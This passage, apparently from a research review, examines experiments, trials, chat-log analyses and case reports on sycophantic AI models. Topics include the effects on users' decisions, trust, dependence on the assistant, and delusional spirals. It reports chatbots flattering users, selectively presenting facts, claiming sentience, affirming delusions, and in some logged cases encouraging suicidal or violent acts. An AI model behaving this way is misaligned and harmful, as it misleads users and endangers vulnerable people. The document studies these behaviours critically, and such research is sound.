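Before publishing the results, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers recruited through mailing lists in experimental economics, the study of judgment, and human-computer interaction. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that chats would make choices diverge. That share was similar across fields and levels of seniority.

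There were good reasons to expect this. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, had shown that examples drawn from a user's guess can make the user more confident in it. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may also have strengthened the expectation by asking about sycophancy first. Respondents who went on to predict individual tasks expected an average increase of 0.08 standard deviations, so they were wrong more about the direction of the effect than about its size.

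About a tenth of the experts expected sycophancy to backfire by making users resist the flattery or rethink their position. They made up nearly three quarters of those who predicted convergence. If sycophancy had backfired, the more sycophantic assistant should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Most of the experts who correctly predicted convergence therefore seem to have done so for the wrong reason.

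### A model in which users discount the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect an assistant to favour their side and that users correct for this. In their model, two users start with different estimates of the best choice, μ₁ for the one leaning up and μ₂ for the one leaning down. Without advice, each chooses their own estimate, so the gap between their choices is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₂.

The assistant has some information about the best choice, which the model represents as a number *s*. Its message to each user is that number, shifted towards the user's leaning by an amount β, the strength of its sycophancy. The user leaning up receives s + β, and the user leaning down receives s − β. Users do not know the β of this particular assistant, but they know the average for assistants in general, β̄. They subtract that average slant from the message, then give the corrected message a weight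 *w* and their own estimate a weight 1 − *w*:

choice of the user leaning up = (1 − w)μ₁ + w(s + β − β̄)

choice of the user leaning down = (1 − w)μ₂ + w(s − β + β̄)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new gap. The assistant's information *s* cancels because both users received the same information. Taking away the original gap, Δμ, leaves:

change in divergence = w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

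If the assistant is exactly as sycophantic as users expect, β equals β̄, the change is −wΔμ, and choices converge no matter how sycophantic the assistant is. If it is more sycophantic than expected, choices converge less, and they diverge only when the unexpected part of the slant exceeds half the original gap.

If the baseline assistant was as sycophantic as participants expected, the equation gives a *w* of 0.21 for an original gap of 1.03 and a change of −0.216, meaning that people gave the advice about a fifth of the weight. To produce a change of −0.033, the more sycophantic assistant would have had to slant its message by 0.44 standard deviations more than participants expected. Divergence would begin when this excess slant reached 0.51 standard deviations.

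The weight *w* is smaller when users are more certain of their own estimate, when the assistant's information is less reliable, or when sycophancy varies unpredictably from one assistant to another. In this model, unpredictable sycophancy harms users more than a constant amount, because users can estimate a constant slant and subtract it. The model also assumes that the assistant shifts its message but leaves nothing out. The real assistants left out opposing arguments, which users cannot recover by subtracting an average slant.

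A mildly sycophantic assistant can bring trusting users closer together, because its advice to each of them contains the same information. Convergence alone therefore does not show that users discount the advice for its slant. Suppose Ana starts at 6 and Ben at 2. The assistant's information points to 4, but it shifts its recommendation by 1 towards each user's starting position, so it recommends 5 to Ana and 3 to Ben. If both take the recommendation at face value and move halfway towards it, they end at 5.5 and 2.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.

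The more direct evidence for discounting is that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged by 0.287 standard deviations with the baseline assistant, while those who used them less often converged by 0.066. The researchers interpret this to mean that experienced users know how much slant to expect. But frequent users also rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may just have paid more attention to the advice.

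The results with the more sycophantic assistant help to separate these explanations. In the model, people who underestimate the slant converge less than others by the same amount, 2w(β̄ − their estimate), whichever assistant they have. If underestimation explained the difference between frequent and infrequent users, that difference should have been about 0.22 with both assistants, but it was only 0.03 with the more sycophantic one. Differences in attention fit this result better. If frequent users gave the advice more weight, they would converge more with the baseline assistant, but the extra weight would hardly matter with the more sycophantic one, whose effect on the gap was close to zero.

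Results split by participants' use of AI fit discounting better. With the more sycophantic assistant, choices still converged by 0.121 among people who said they used AI for personal advice, but diverged by 0.075 among other participants. Because the researchers could not randomly assign people's habits, neither comparison can show whether discounting explains the results. An experiment could test this by telling some participants in advance how slanted their assistant would be.

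The model also covers only a single message. Chandra and colleagues simulated longer exchanges in which users knew that the program might be sycophantic. A program that selected true facts misled these simulated users more often than one that could also invent facts, apparently because selection is harder to detect. Both assistants in the decision experiment slanted their advice largely by selecting which facts to present.

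### Other explanations for the convergence

Two results suggest that the chats did not narrow the gap merely by confusing people. Confused people would choose more randomly, which would move those near the ends of a scale towards the middle, but it would not make their answers more accurate. In the tasks with right answers, accuracy improved. Outside the three two-option tasks, the researchers also found no significant link between the amount of convergence and how close people's choices were to the end of the scale.

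In the baseline chats, each additional supporting argument was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing argument with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. Opposing arguments therefore did not appear to carry extra weight, as they might if users had not yet thought of them. If anything, the association was stronger for supporting arguments. Supporting arguments also did not strengthen the effect of opposing ones, as they would if support made criticism easier to accept.

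Other details of the conversations suggest that information mattered. The gap was narrower when the assistant gave more checkable facts and, in tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The gap was wider when more of the assistant's arguments supported the user. One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the table clearly shows a wider gap. Supporting arguments predicted choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three, in line with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Within the more sycophantic chats, however, flattery predicted choices about as well as agreement did.

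These are all correlations within randomly assigned groups. A participant who was already wavering may have asked questions that prompted the AI to give more facts and opposing arguments, and would have moved towards the middle anyway.

The delay before deciding is harder to rule out as an explanation for the average effect of getting advice. People who choose immediately after stating a leaning may want to be consistent, and three minutes of conversation about anything could weaken that desire. But delay cannot explain the difference between the two assistants, because chats with both lasted equally long. The evidence for the effect of additional sycophancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for the average effect of getting advice.

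Choices may also converge because assistants tend to propose compromises. In the published conversations, the baseline assistant suggested contributing 40% to 50% to the group fund and putting 20% of the portfolio into stocks. Even the more sycophantic assistant suggested splitting the portfolio equally. Moderate advice would make people's choices more similar whether or not moderation was right for them. The researchers could test this by counting how often an assistant suggested a middle option and checking whether choices still converged when it did not.

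### Other models and users' preferences

The results matter more because both models were more sycophantic than most. Of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the baseline assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. The researchers conclude that existing models are not sycophantic enough to make choices diverge.

That conclusion applies to these tasks and to first replies. In 27% of cases, the judge found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted these replies as perfectly balanced, although a reply with no arguments can still be full of praise. This pulls the models' scores towards 50%. However, the measures of agreement and flattery give the same ranking, with the more sycophantic version above every other model.

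Companies might still increase sycophancy if customers wanted it. Participants rated each chat from 1 to 5 and said whether they would want the same chatbot again. They rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. All three differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. Participants were about five percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

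These answers do not suggest that people want more sycophancy than assistants already have, but they also do not show that people would prefer less. Other evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an approving assistant to a condemning one, while Naveed and Fain found that sycophantic assistants were rated no better than the default.

People might also seek advice mainly on matters where it widens the gap between them. Before each of the first nine tasks, participants said whether they would rather chat about that task or a later one. They were more interested in chatting about complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less interested in chatting about moral ones. The baseline assistant narrowed the gap by about 0.20 whether or not they had wanted the chat. However, choosing between two laboratory tasks is quite different from deciding to ask a chatbot about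 a partner.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment's conditions were mild, with chats of at most about four minutes and replies that were usually two sentences long. Most participants stopped before the time limit, so they had enough time for these decisions, but beliefs that build up over weeks could not form. Participants could earn a 25-cent bonus for being engaged and staying on topic, which may have made them pay more attention to the advice than people usually do. The researchers also tested longer replies, but they measured only the balance of arguments, not the effect on choices.

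The buttons in one task, a question about carbon offsets, wrongly implied that someone who valued an offset more would accept a smaller payment to give it up. Leaving out this task increases the convergence slightly, from 0.216 to 0.237.

None of the 30 tasks concerned participants' own relationships, and few touched on their identity. Conlon and Schwardmann say sycophancy may have stronger effects in these areas, and they cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as suggestive evidence.

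The ready-made opening message made the tasks even less like real conflicts, because it stated a leaning but gave no history, grievance or flattering account of the user's conduct. The rules of each task were also the same for everyone, so the assistant could offer information that did not depend on the user's leaning. In the model, this shared information brings people closer to agreement. An assistant consulted about a quarrel has only the account that one person chose to give. If both people consult it, each tells a different story, and its advice to them may have little in common even without sycophancy.

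## Trust, preference and dependence over time

The chats in the decision tasks lasted a few minutes, which is long enough to find out whether people like an assistant but too short for a habit to form. Someone may like an assistant without relying on it. They might enjoy being told they were right to quarrel with their sister, then apologise to her anyway. Someone may also trust an assistant without depending on it, accepting everything it tells them about grammar but hardly noticing when it is unavailable. Dependence takes the longest to study because it is a lasting tendency to rely on the assistant.

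Ibrahim and colleagues collected evidence on trust, preference and dependence in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. Every assistant ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. One study was a three-week trial, which they describe as the first long-term experiment on how sycophancy affects users.

### Preference depends on the alternatives

In the choice study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, for three turns each and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant as the one they would most want to continue talking to, compared with the roughly one third expected if people had no preference. The reported test statistic implies that 125 and 102 people chose the other two, so the sycophantic assistant was chosen more than twice as often as either.

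People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say their assistant was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they chose an assistant because its advice was the most useful.

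Participants could not choose an ordinary assistant, though. The neutral one had validation edited out, so it was probably less affirming than most products. The study shows that many people prefer active affirmation to none, but not that they want more than they already get.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an assistant more sycophantic than their imitation of ChatGPT slightly lowered its ratings for usefulness and enjoyment, and did not make people more likely to want to use it again.

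A third experiment, by Hall and Hart, included both kinds of comparison. *Computers in Human Behavior* published it online in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of the 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their choice that mattered to them with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use it again. People with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

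Lee gives no effect sizes. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for a difference between two of them would extend about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the default and validating chatbots. Longer messages also may not show deeper thought, because people may write more to defend their views when they are challenged.

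| Study | The sycophantic assistant's rival | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging | Sycophantic |
| Hall and Hart | Challenging | Sycophantic |
| Hall and Hart | Default | Little difference |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | No clear preference for sycophantic |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitation of ChatGPT | Slightly, the less sycophantic one |

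All five rows fit a curve in which people like an assistant more as it challenges them less and approves of them more, up to roughly the level of approval in ordinary products. Beyond that level, extra approval doesn't make people like the assistant more and may start to annoy them.

The tasks could also explain the pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss their own lives, as did Hall and Hart, and feeling understood matters a lot in such conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly gave people decisions about money. Sympathy is little help with a task like estimating a tax bill, and the more sycophantic assistant in their study also supplied fewer facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test several levels of sycophancy, including the default, on both a personal problem and a financial one.

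Even if the curve is right, a company can make its assistant more sycophantic than users want. OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after three days. Lee recounts the company's explanation that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. People may like a single flattering reply but still dislike an assistant that flatters them in every reply.

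### Trust in friendly and unfriendly assistants

Whether sycophancy increases trust seems to depend on the assistant's manner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, the experiment mentioned earlier for its small effect on attitudes to self-driving cars, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people chat briefly about the cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. They instructed two sycophantic versions to start with a balanced view and then adjust their replies to align with and compliment the user. They instructed the other two to stay balanced whatever the user wrote. One version in each pair was warm and enthusiastic, and the other was neutral or detached. All four drew on the same collection of articles about the cars.

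Sycophancy raised trust in the unfriendly version and lowered it in the friendly one. Sun and Wang attribute both results to perceived authenticity, or how genuine the assistant seemed. People took the unfriendly assistant's agreement as sincere when it shifted to the user's opinion, but found the friendly assistant less genuine when it did the same.

Self-driving cars were a suitable topic because opinions on them were almost evenly divided. In a pretest with 101 people, 45% were positive and 40% negative, whereas 70% took a positive position on climate change. Assistants that agreed with their users therefore took different positions with different participants, rather than simply repeating a popular opinion.

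The versions differed moderately in sycophancy. In a second pretest, 98 people gave the sycophantic versions an average sycophancy score of 4.03 and the others 3.21. The test statistic implies a Cohen's d of about 0.7, much smaller than the 2.32 that Rehani and colleagues found between assistants instructed to flatter and those instructed to challenge. A stronger contrast might have produced larger effects on trust, or made the flattery obvious enough to put people off in both styles.

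The sycophantic versions also changed position during the chat, first presenting both sides of the argument and then moving towards the participant's view. Participants could see this shift, which may be why the friendly sycophantic version seemed insincere. Users would see no such shift in an assistant that agreed from its first reply.

Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern, in which approving replies earned more moral trust than condemning ones only in the plain style. Two experiments on different topics therefore suggest that the effects of friendliness and agreement on trust are not additive, and that a warm assistant may gain little trust by agreeing.

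An early experiment found that sycophancy reduced trust. In 2024, María Victoria Carro had 100 people answer factual questions with either the standard ChatGPT of the time or a version customised to be sycophantic. They had to use the assistant at first and could then decide whether to continue. People with the sycophantic version reported less trust in it and were less willing to keep using it. The models are now out of date, but the task helps to explain the result. Users can discover that an assistant has endorsed a wrong answer to a factual question, but they can't look up whether a personal decision, such as cancelling a holiday with a friend, was right.

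### Acting on an answer

Trust matters mostly because people who trust an assistant may stop checking its answers. Yazan and colleagues examined that behaviour closely in a browser-tracking experiment, but their two chatbots, both based on GPT-4.1, differed in warmth and not in whether they agreed with the user. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen when participants first saw each question, so it could not have been responding to their opinion.

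The warm chatbot gave the neutral chatbot's answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. When an answer was wrong, participants' odds of accepting it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (95% interval for the odds ratio roughly 1.1 to 3.9). At that ratio, a person who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm chatbot's.

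Warmth appears to have made participants more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. The odds of accepting a right answer rose almost as much as the odds of accepting a wrong one, although the increase for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version did not give significantly fewer correct answers. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

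The researchers detected no effect of warmth on checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. General trust in chatbots predicted whether people checked, but participants reported their trust after the task, so what they found when they checked may have influenced their answers. People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate on average, while those who consulted ordinary websites were not.

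A study by Liao and Sundar also points to the influence of style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Verification tools helped restore some scepticism. Neither study shows what happens when an assistant repeats the user's own mistake. Bo and colleagues' experiment on faulty programs comes closer, since its sycophantic chatbot supported students' misconceptions.

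The evidence on reliance for personal advice is mostly self-reported. In the three-week trial, participants who used the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral or challenging one. The trial's topics were actions that might be unwise, so following the advice may have been a mistake more often than usual.

People seem to follow much of the advice that AI assistants give. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which about three quarters of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. In a South Korean government survey described by Lee, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had consulted it about their mental health or for counselling, and 17.8% of those 449 said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.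 Neither figure shows how many would have done the same without the advice, and neither study varied how sycophantic the assistant was.

### Support that people usually seek from each other

Before the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three shorter studies to find out what a sycophantic assistant might replace. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI chatbot. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and rated how much of each kind of support the assistant had given them.

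| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI (d) | Sycophantic assistant rated above neutral (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence and clarity about next steps | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic assistant had its largest advantage in emotional and esteem support, the two kinds of support that people most wanted from other people. It had no detectable advantage in providing information. If people turn to an AI for facts and to friends for comfort, the sycophantic assistant's advantage is in the support they would otherwise seek from friends.

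In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice about their situation. They discussed the situation with one of the same two assistants and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

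These are predictions about conversations that did not take place. Feeling that one has talked enough about a problem can also be a relief, both to the person and to their friends. It would be harmful if it kept someone with a bad plan from talking to a friend who would have objected. The study can't show how often that would happen because it did not measure what the confidants would have advised.

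### Three weeks with one assistant

The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant or to a no-chat control group. Participants with an assistant had four conversations a week, each up to 20 turns long, and chose a topic each time. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

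The trial had four primary outcomes. Three were measured before and after the three weeks: how understood participants felt by other people, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves. The fourth, measured weekly, was how inclined participants were to seek personal advice from their assistant compared with close friends and family.

Only the fourth differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Both groups still preferred to ask people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (d = 0.19, p = 0.034 after correction). By the end, participants in that group were almost as inclined to ask the assistant as people close to them.

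| Outcome, sycophantic compared with neutral | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people in one's own life | 0.11 | 0.080 |

The self-rating result differs from that of Rathje and colleagues, whose sycophantic assistants led people to rate themselves as better than average. Their participants rated themselves right after a conversation about politics, whereas those in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did so at the end of three weeks of conversations about personal matters, so any boost from a single chat had time to fade. The neutral assistant used for comparison in that trial may also have made some participants feel good about themselves.

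The narrower gap is the trial's main evidence on dependence, but it is limited. The gap appeared early and stayed about the same size for three weeks, whereas a growing habit should have made it wider. The measure records whom people say they would ask, and the trial did not test whom they actually asked when a new problem came up. Participants also used the assistant on a fixed schedule and earned an extra $10 for completing it, so their attendance is not a sign of attachment.

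One measure that did grow was how understood participants felt by their assistant. It rose slightly over the weeks in both the sycophantic and neutral groups, and the sycophantic group started higher and rose faster. The assistants did not remember past conversations, so the increase can't have come from their knowing more about the person. Participants may have learned how to explain themselves to the assistant or become used to it. Many commercial assistants do remember past conversations, which may strengthen the feeling, but the trial did not test this.

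The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change, to examine the narrower gap. It attributed 59% of the effect to feeling understood by the AI, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. The researchers calculated each figure separately. The figures add up to more than 100% because people who felt understood also tended to find the chats helpful and pleasant, so they do not show which of the three mattered. Greater certainty did not account for the effect.

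Dropout was about even across the groups, so it is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers filled in missing answers using a statistical method that assumes people's earlier answers are a good guide to the missing ones. That assumption would fail if, say, people in the sycophantic group fell out with a friend and left the study before the next survey.

### Satisfaction with other people

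In the result that drew the most attention, participants with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral assistant. Their average ratings across the three weeks were 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7, respectively (d = 0.20, p = 0.022 after correction). Both groups were fairly satisfied, and the difference was about a fifth of a point.

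Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, not as a test of a main hypothesis. They corrected the p-value for comparisons between groups within one set of hypotheses, but not for all the secondary outcomes in the trial. With many such outcomes, one or two can differ by chance, so the result needs to be replicated as a primary outcome in a new sample.

The difference in satisfaction is also between two groups of AI users. The no-chat control group was not asked about satisfaction, because it took only the first and last surveys and the question appeared only in the surveys between them. We therefore cannot tell from the trial whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral assistant could plausibly have raised it, since offering several perspectives on a quarrel with a partner might help someone handle it better.

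The groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people (d = −0.03). If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.18 to 0.12. A large reduction in social time is therefore unlikely, but a small one, nearly as large as the difference in satisfaction, remains possible.

To explain the lower satisfaction, Ibrahim and colleagues compared how understood participants felt by other people and by their assistant. Participants in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the assistant, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. In the mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers conclude that an assistant that offers understanding without effort makes human company seem worse by comparison.

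The analysis only weakly supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The researchers randomized which assistant people used, but not how understood they felt. Someone who had a bad week with their family would probably feel less understood by them and less satisfied with their social life, whichever assistant they used.

A further problem is that the gap is calculated as one rating, feeling understood by people, minus another, feeling understood by the AI. Even if feeling understood by the AI had no effect on anyone's social life, the sycophantic assistant would narrow the gap by raising the second rating. Across participants, a narrow gap would still go with low satisfaction, because some people have a narrow gap only because their friends do not understand them. A mediation analysis multiplies these two associations, so it would produce an indirect effect where none exists.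 The researchers found that feeling understood by the AI did not explain the lower satisfaction on its own, as one would expect if it had no effect.

This problem affects only the explanation for the difference in satisfaction. Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so something about the assistants, or chance, must have produced the difference itself. The team's follow-up experiment on conflicts makes it less likely that the sycophantic assistant had turned people against those they quarrelled with. Researchers could test the comparison explanation directly by varying how understanding an assistant seems while keeping its agreement constant.

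The researchers also looked for people who were especially susceptible, but the effects on the trial's primary outcomes did not depend significantly on the strength of participants' social networks, how agreeable they were, or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. They conclude that sycophancy can have lasting effects on the median user, though the trial covered only three weeks of regular use and did not follow anyone afterward.

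### Other trials that lasted weeks

Several other teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots for weeks, but varied something other than sycophancy. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what kind of conversation they had. The assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

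The trials by Kirk and colleagues come closer to measuring dependence. They used steering vectors to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by acting as a friend. Over four weeks, participants found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing, while their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is typical of dependence. But a model can seek companionship without agreeing with the user, so the result does not establish that sycophancy has the same effect.

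beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week study in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to interact with a chatbot called Sam, interact with another person, or write a short daily journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be consistently supportive, but students who talked to it did not gain the same psychological benefits as those who talked to a peer. Because everyone in the chatbot group used the same supportive version, the study can't show whether a less supportive one would have done better or worse.

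In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, too, the sycophantic assistant made people feel better after each conversation but did not change their emotional well-being compared with the neutral or challenging assistant. It did not provide the benefits that people usually get from feeling understood by someone close to them, and the trial detected no emotional harm.

Psychologists disagree about whether "dependence" describes what researchers have observed in chatbot users so far. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but found that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead. A person who asks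 an assistant about every disagreement with a partner could be anywhere on that spectrum, depending on whether they can still decide without it.

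## Evidence from chat logs, case reports and simulated users

Lawsuits and news reports describe far worse outcomes than a slight drop in satisfaction with one's social life. In early 2025, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra and colleagues recount his story and report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases. They also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", but most of the research concerns delusions, a symptom of psychosis in which a person holds firm beliefs despite strong evidence against them.

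### Why experiments on volunteers miss rare harm

Suppose 1,500 volunteers use a sycophantic assistant and none of them develops a delusion. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no case among *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 1,500 people it gives 0.2%. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and 0.2% of them would be 2.4 million people.

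That number is an upper limit and doesn't measure how many people are harmed. A study that finds no cases is also compatible with a rate of zero. If the rate were one in a million, a group of 1,500 volunteers would include no cases 99.85% of the time.

Even the upper limit applies only to people who resemble the volunteers and use an assistant as they did. Most experiments last minutes, and researchers cannot ethically assign people with delusions to an assistant that affirms them. The rate could be well above 0.2% among people prone to psychosis who talk to a chatbot through the night for months.

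An increase in psychosis would be hard to detect even in larger experiments, because some people develop it without using a chatbot. If one person in 10,000 would develop it during a study anyway, and a sycophantic assistant doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of what we know about severe harm therefore comes from people who have already suffered it.

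### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through a public survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. They left out logs that were not in English, that they could not easily process, or that showed no signs of delusions. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

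The team wrote 28 codes to record features of individual messages, such as whether a user endorsed a delusion or a chatbot claimed to have feelings. Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to the whole collection. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures depend on a broad definition that includes "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, as a good counsellor also does. These summaries made up 36.3% of its messages. Telling users that their ideas had grand or historic significance, which the chatbot did in 37.5% of its messages, is a clearer sign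 of sycophancy.

The researchers manually checked every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, then looked at the chatbot's next few replies.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

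Elsewhere, the paper gives 17% instead of 33.3% for encouraging violence. Even the lower figure is alarming, but a few participants may have written many of these messages, so the percentages could be very different in another group of 19 people.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had selected users because they had reported harm, and that the results do not reflect typical use or its newest models (Business Standard, 2026). The study cannot show how common delusions are among users, because the researchers excluded logs without them, but the logs are still a record of what the chatbot wrote to these 19 people.

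The study also lacks a comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, so we can't tell whether the rate of sycophancy was unusual. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests, the default GPT-5.4-mini also validated users in most of its replies. The two studies used different definitions, but high rates of validation are not confined to conversations that end badly.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but this finding calls for similar caution. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

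### Whether the chatbot or the illness came first

A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication when he began spending most evenings with an AI. The chatbot may have slowed his recovery, but it can't have caused his first symptoms.

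Other case reports include possible causes besides the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a manic episode brought on by drugs. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which can accompany a physical illness.

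Case reports are good evidence that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions in people who are seriously ill, but they cannot show how those patients would have fared without the chatbot.

Health records cover more patients than individual case reports. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients at one large medical centre. The records will miss cases where the doctor never asked about chatbots. Of the cases found, 61% were in people having their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be especially vulnerable, but they may also be younger and use chatbots more, or their doctors may ask more about recent changes in their lives.

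Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the 19 participants' logs to investigate the direction of influence. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much one endorsement raised the odds of another and how quickly that effect faded.

| Influence of a delusional message | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded |
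|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fit the data much better than one that left it out. Summed over whole conversations, the chatbot influenced itself more than it influenced the user. Its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. Mehta and colleagues point out that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to keep the delusions going than sycophancy, which public discussion blames.

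Their method tests whether one series of messages helps to predict another, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. It could also show influence where there was none, because the labels for users' messages were often wrong. Human raters found that about a third of the messages marked delusional were not. If the chatbot merely echoed the user, its reply would be a second imperfect measure of the user's state of mind. Two such measures predict the user's next message better than one, so the chatbot would appear to influence the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the labels are free of error. They also note that a label describes what someone wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

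### A week of ordinary conversations with Claude

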